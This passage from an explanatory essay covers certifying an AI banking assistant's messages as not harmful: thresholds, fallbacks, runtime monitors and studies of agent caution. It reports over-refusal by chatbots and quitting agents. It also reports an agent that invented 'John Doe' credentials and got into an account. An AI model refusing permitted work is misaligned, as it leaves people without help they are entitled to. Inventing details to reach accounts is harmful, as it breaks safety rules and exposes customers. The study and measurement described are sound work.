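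Ratings alone can't establish the limit either. The earlier figure of one in 105 was the chance that a single further speaker has a lower threshold than all 104 raters. The chance that at least one of the next hundred speakers does is 100/204, or about 49%. The outer limit should therefore lie some way below the lowest threshold in the data, and how far below is a judgment about what "harmful" means. One way to test a limit of 0.30 is to look at messages just below it and ask what a person who called them harmful would have misunderstood. If that person need not have misunderstood anything, the limit is too high.

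Whoever sets the limit will also face pressure to raise it, because a higher limit lets the assistant send more. If 0.30 is clearly low enough, 0.31 will seem low enough too, and ten such increases bring the limit back to 0.40. The bank should judge each proposed change against its original evidence, not against the last limit it accepted.

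## Deciding what the system does in borderline cases

Message B is borderline whether the borderline region runs from 0.40 to 0.60 or from 0.30 to 0.70, so the verifier returns "undecided". If the assistant would otherwise send B, it still has to decide what to do. It could send nothing, but that has a drawback too, because the account in B might have suited the customer.

### Four ways to handle message B

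The simplest fallback action is to withhold B. The bank can still prove "always not harmful", but the system also withholds every harmless message in the undecided region.

The bank could also deliver B with a warning. A label saying that some people would consider the message harmful wouldn't help the customer much. A useful warning would tell her about the withdrawal charge, and then the bank might as well move the mention of the charge to the first line. Either change produces a new message, and the verifier has to check its degree of harm. A score of 0.25 would solve the problem, but at 0.42 the new message would be as undecided as B was.

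Stopping to ask a person works well when a fact is missing and the person can supply it, as when the customer says whether she has other savings. It works less well when the message is borderline even when all the facts are known. If the bank picks its reviewers from people like the 100 customers it surveyed, 30% of them will call B harmful, and whether a customer receives B will depend on who is on duty. A reviewer with the authority to decide is more useful if the bank records her decisions and follows them in later cases, but she is then drawing a line between harmful and harmless messages.

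The bank can also set a threshold itself by announcing that it will treat messages at 0.50 or above as harmful. B then passes and C fails. This treats like cases alike and needs no reviewer, but the certificate should record that the bank chose the threshold.

### Weighing the two mistakes

To choose between sending and withholding, the bank can compare the expected costs of the two possible mistakes. Let p be the probability that a message is harmful, H the cost of delivering a harmful message and R the cost of needlessly refusing a harmless one. The bank should refuse when

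p × H > (1 − p) × R

or equivalently when H/R > (1 − p)/p. B is harmful at two of the five thresholds. If that means p = 0.4, the bank should refuse B when a harmful delivery costs more than 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as much as a needless refusal. For C, with p = 0.8, a quarter as much is enough.

But "two thresholds in five" is a count of ways to make "harmful" precise. Reading it as a probability assumes that one of the thresholds is the real one, as epistemicists believe, and that all five are equally likely to be it. A supervaluationist thinks there is no hidden fact about B for p to measure. She can still use 0.4 in the formula, but only as a policy of weighting the admissible thresholds equally. She could also drop p and compare the worst cases, which means refusing B whenever H is greater than R.

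The choice of p makes a large difference to the answer:

| Source of p for message B | p | Refuse B if H is more than |
|---|---|---|
| Nine thresholds from 0.30 to 0.70, equal weight | 0.44 | 1.25 × R |
| Five thresholds from 0.40 to 0.60, equal weight | 0.40 | 1.5 × R |
| Share of the 100 customers | 0.30 | 2.3 × R |
| Uniform distribution from 0.40 to 0.60 | 0.25 | 3 × R |
| Triangular distribution with its peak at 0.50 | 0.125 | 7 × R |

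If a harmful delivery is ten times as bad as a needless refusal, refusing is the better choice in every row, and the bank doesn't need to settle the dispute about p. If it is only twice as bad, the better choice depends on the row, and someone has to defend using one of them.

H also raises a difficulty, because B leaves the customer equally badly off whether the threshold is 0.45 or 0.50. Any cost that arises only if B counts as "harmful" must therefore depend on the classification itself, like a fine or a broken promise. A bank that cares only about what happens to the customer should weigh B's expected damage against its expected benefit, which requires no threshold.

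The same formula gives the value of asking a reviewer. If H is 10, R is 1 and p is 0.4, refusing B has an expected loss of 0.6, so a reviewer who always gave the right answer would be worth up to 0.6 per message. But if epistemicists are right, no reviewer can know the answer in a borderline case, and her opinion is worth that much only when the doubt is about the facts of the case.

### Monitors that can return "undecided"

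A runtime monitor is a program that watches a system while it runs and reports whether it has kept to a rule. Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, in *Runtime verification for LTL and TLTL*, gave such monitors three verdicts: true, false and inconclusive. Bollig (2026), in *Runtime Verification*, a set of lecture notes, explains them in terms of what an observer knows. If the monitor sees everything but knows nothing about how the system works, the definitions are:

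- True: every possible continuation of what the monitor has seen satisfies the property.
- False: every possible continuation violates it.
- Inconclusive: some continuations satisfy it and others don't.

A verdict of true or false is permanent, because more observations can only rule out continuations.

For "always not harmful", a single message D makes the verdict false. If the assistant can run forever, the verdict never becomes true, since the next message could always be D. With a limit of 20 messages, it becomes true after the twentieth if none was harmful. Some properties, such as "the assistant sends infinitely many reminders", never get a verdict, because any finite record could continue in a way that satisfies the property or in a way that violates it.

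Message B creates a different kind of doubt, because no later message will settle whether B was harmful. Measurement error adds another. *RobTL* (2022), which describes a logic for testing how robust machines are, returns "unknown" when a threshold lies inside the confidence interval of a measured distance. A monitor that reports all these doubts with the same question mark hides what the bank needs to know to choose a fallback:

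| Source of the doubt | Example | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| The future | no harmful message so far | the end of a limited trajectory |
| Measurement | a reading of 0.37, with an error of up to 0.05 | a more accurate scorer |
| Missing facts | whether the customer has other savings | asking her |
| The word | B, at exactly 0.45 | only a decision about how to treat it |

The bank may also be unsure of the total if it starts monitoring a customer who has already received messages for years. *Monitoring Discounted Sum Properties* (2026) studies running totals in which older values count for less, and proves that no fixed waiting time guarantees an exact verdict. Suppose each message does at most 0.05 of harm and a tenth of the total fades with each new message. The messages that the monitor missed could contribute up to 0.50 at the start, 0.17 after ten more messages and 0.06 after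 twenty. This maximum never reaches zero, so a total close to the limit may stay undecided. The bank can avoid the problem by adding the maximum to the total.

*Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (Kekatos, Nikou and colleagues, 2026) uses four verdicts: satisfied, presumably satisfied, presumably violated and violated. "Presumably" means that the verdict rests on a fallible test, here a list of suspicious words, not that later events might change it. The operator chooses whether the system refuses a "presumably violated" action or refers it to a person. In a set of nine designed attacks, refusing such actions stopped all nine. Referring them to a person stopped eight, but only because the researchers counted the one referred case as a successful attack.

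### What caution cost in experiments

In *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself*, Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when AI agents are allowed to quit a task. They gave 12 language models 144 simulated tasks in which the user's instructions left out something important. In one task, the user asks the agent to send all his Bitcoin to the address in a note, but the note contains two addresses. Another language model scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

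Telling the agents merely that they could quit raised safety by 0.17 on average. Telling them that they must quit if, for instance, they could not rule out bad consequences raised it by 0.40, while helpfulness fell by only 0.03. The averages combine very different models:

| Model | Tasks quit | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 72% | 1.01 → 2.22 | 1.05 → 1.03 |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 0.89 → 1.87 | 1.16 → 0.85 |
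| GPT-5 | 12% | 1.78 → 2.11 | 1.96 → 1.91 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0.45 → 0.41 | 0.78 → 0.81 |

The six proprietary models gained 0.64 in safety and lost about 0.10 in helpfulness. The open models mostly did not follow the instruction, and their helpfulness rose slightly, which makes the overall loss in helpfulness look smaller.

Two features of the test also favour quitting. An agent that takes no risky action automatically gets the top safety score, so part of the gain comes from the scoring. Most agents also scored only about 1 out of 3 for helpfulness already, so quitting could not lower that score much. Bonagiri and colleagues acknowledge that quitting is a coarse response and that asking a question would often be better. Asking would have helped with the Bitcoin transfer, since the user knew which address he meant, but nobody has that kind of answer about message B.

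Blocking single actions has had less encouraging results. Dantas and colleagues measure it by the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly without breaking a safety rule. They report that in *The Verifier Tax* (Sah, Sah and colleagues, 2026), blocking 94% of unsafe actions still left this rate below 5% in most settings. In that study, two small open models handled airline bookings and shop orders, with and without a verifier that knew the rules.

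| Model and task | Completed without verifier | Completed safely | Completed with verifier | Completed safely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 0.0% | 23.3% | 0.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 0.0% | 21.5% | 0.6% |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 0.7% | 25.3% | 4.7% |
| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 2.6% | 5.5% | 2.9% |

Safe success was just as rare without the verifier, so blocking did not cause the low rates. Adding the verifier did not raise them much, and it used 2.0 to 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as the plain agent. The verifier caught 94% of forbidden proposals for one model on the retail tasks, but a single missed proposal makes a whole task unsafe. Most violations on those tasks involved made-up details. When one user hesitated to share her information, the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345 and got into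 an account. Dantas and colleagues point out that the finding rests on this one study and needs replication.

Agents recover better from a refusal when it includes what to change. Kekatos and colleagues simulated 400 medical evacuations with a simple planning program that did not include the rules for sharing patients' records. Without the monitor, the planner delivered the record every time but broke a rule in 77% of missions. Adding the monitor eliminated the violations and reduced deliveries to 85%. The monitor refused something in 308 missions, and in 80.5% of those the planner still found a permitted way to deliver. In the other 60, no permitted destination was within reach, so the rules themselves prevented delivery. The planner had a ready response to each kind of refusal, such as trying the next hospital or requesting permission. Similarly, the savings assistant would do better with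 "the charge is in the last line" than with "refused".

### Current rates of needless refusal

Chatbots refuse some harmless requests too, and how many depends heavily on the model and the subject. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, by Jordan (2026), describes the older tests of over-refusal as close to saturated, meaning current models pass nearly all of them. But *RefusalBench* (2026) found that refusal rates for identical biology prompts ranged from 0.6% to 94.9% across models. Three models refused more than half of the prompts written as legitimate research requests. GPT-5.5 refused 57.9% of these and only 51.9% of the borderline ones, so its refusal rate did not rise with the risk.

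Developers sometimes accept such refusals deliberately. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for Claude Fable 5.1 because the model is skilled at hacking, knowing this would block some benign or borderline uses. In tests of its coding agent, Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably than its predecessor, but also refused more legitimate ones. Reducing one kind of error doesn't have to increase the other. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 kept a high rate of harmless responses to harmful requests while having one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. A model that is better at telling clear cases apart can make fewer mistakes of both kinds, though it will still need a policy for message B.

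How much a refusal reduces a system's usefulness depends on what happens next. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports two scores for Claude Fable 5 on a test of graduate-level science. The score was 93.18% when a weaker model retried the questions that Fable refused, and 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. Across a suite of tests, counting refusals as failures lowered the score only from 75.14% to 74.92%, so an average can hide a large loss in one field. Changing what the model delivers can prevent some refusals. Jordan rewrote 265 refused requests for usable material, such as instructions, as requests for an explanation of the same topic, and 263 were no longer refused.

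Jordan also found that whether a model refuses a request can depend on what it was asked before. He asked nine models for negative opinions about kinds of institutions, either directly or after they had refused a more extreme version of the request. Claude Opus 5 answered 29.3% of the direct requests and 65.8% of those that followed a refusal. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate fell from 24.7% to 1.7%. A bank that wants the same fallback every time should therefore have a separate program apply it rather than rely on the language model's judgment.

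### The loss that a sharp definition would not remove

A sound verifier can also reject safe behaviour for reasons other than vagueness. Pérez-Acle (2026), in *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program*, considers a gatekeeper that, like the guardrails in *Pandora's Toolbox*, decides which programs may run. A program must never perform a certain operation, and the gatekeeper may certify a program only on evidence that a machine can check in finite time.

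Violations can be caught in principle, because a record of the forbidden operation proves that it happened. But no sound rulebook can certify every safe program. Consider programs that search for a solution to a puzzle and perform the forbidden operation only if they find one. Such a program is safe exactly when its puzzle has no solution. If a rulebook certified every safe program, one could run each program while searching for its certificate. Eventually, either the program would solve its puzzle or the certificate would turn up, so one could determine whether any given puzzle has a solution. Alan Turing's work on the halting problem shows that no procedure can do this for every puzzle.

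Pérez-Acle also shows how to build, for any sound rulebook, a safe program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify it, so the search never ends and the program is safe. The program is only slightly longer than the code that checks the rulebook's certificates. A time limit on programs makes their safety decidable, but for some programs, a checker that is always right needs about as long as running the program for the whole limit.

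The forbidden operation in these proofs is a precisely specified event, which Pérez-Acle distinguishes from a model of harm. All of the loss he proves would therefore remain even if "harmful" were perfectly sharp. The savings assistant, with its four messages, by contrast loses B only because "harmful" is vague. An assistant that wrote and ran its own programs could suffer both losses, and setting a precise threshold for "harmful" would remove only the loss due to vagueness.

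The first loss may be small in practice. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, of which 1.6% were unsafe. Running each for 128 steps exposed every unsafe one among those he could classify. The main difficulty is programs written to defeat the gatekeeper. He also points out that a gatekeeper doesn't have to classify everything. It needs a checkable list that includes everything it must admit and nothing it must refuse, and it may treat the remaining cases either way. Borderline messages can be among those remaining cases if the bank requires the assistant to send plain reminders, forbids D and leaves B optional.

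### A model certificate

The certificate below covers an assistant that may send message A, which scores 0.40 for financial loss and 0.10 each for distress and loss of considered choice. It certifies one statement: "The total harm that this assistant's messages do to any one customer is below 0.35."

| Item | Entry | What a reviewer should check |
|---|---|---|
| Scale | Scores from 0 to 1 for financial loss, distress and loss of considered choice, measured against a stated default | Do people who disagree about "harmful" still rank messages in the same order on each dimension? Who chose the default? |
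| Weights | Every weighting from 0.2 to 0.6 that sums to 1 | Is A's worst total really 0.28? Would anyone affected defend a weight outside the range? |
| Thresholds covered | Every threshold from 0.35 upwards | The lowest threshold among the raters was 0.40. What would a person who called a message at 0.34 harmful have misunderstood? |
| Measurement error | At most 0.05 on each score, and so at most 0.05 on the weighted total | Is 0.05 the largest possible error or two standard deviations? On which messages did the bank test it, and when? |
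| Trajectory length | One message per customer | Does the count include messages from the bank's other assistants? Does it start again if the customer opens a new account? |
| Fallback action | A separate program withholds every other message. It may send a rewritten version instead if that passes the same check. If silence could cost the customer money, it alerts a named employee. | Do rewritten messages count towards the total? What happens if the employee doesn't answer? How many messages did the program withhold as undecided, and how many as harmful? |

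The proof is that A's worst total is 0.28, and measurement error can raise it only to 0.33, which is below 0.35. The trajectory has to be this short because a second copy of A could bring the total to 0.66. A longer trajectory would require milder messages and a more accurate scorer, or evidence that some of the harm fades.

A reviewer can also use the figures to work out the effect of a stricter entry. If she thinks the certificate should cover thresholds from 0.30, A no longer passes. The bank could make it pass again by reducing the measurement error to less than 0.02, or by justifying a narrower range of weights. With equal weights, for example, A's total is 0.20, and even an error of 0.05 raises it only to 0.25.
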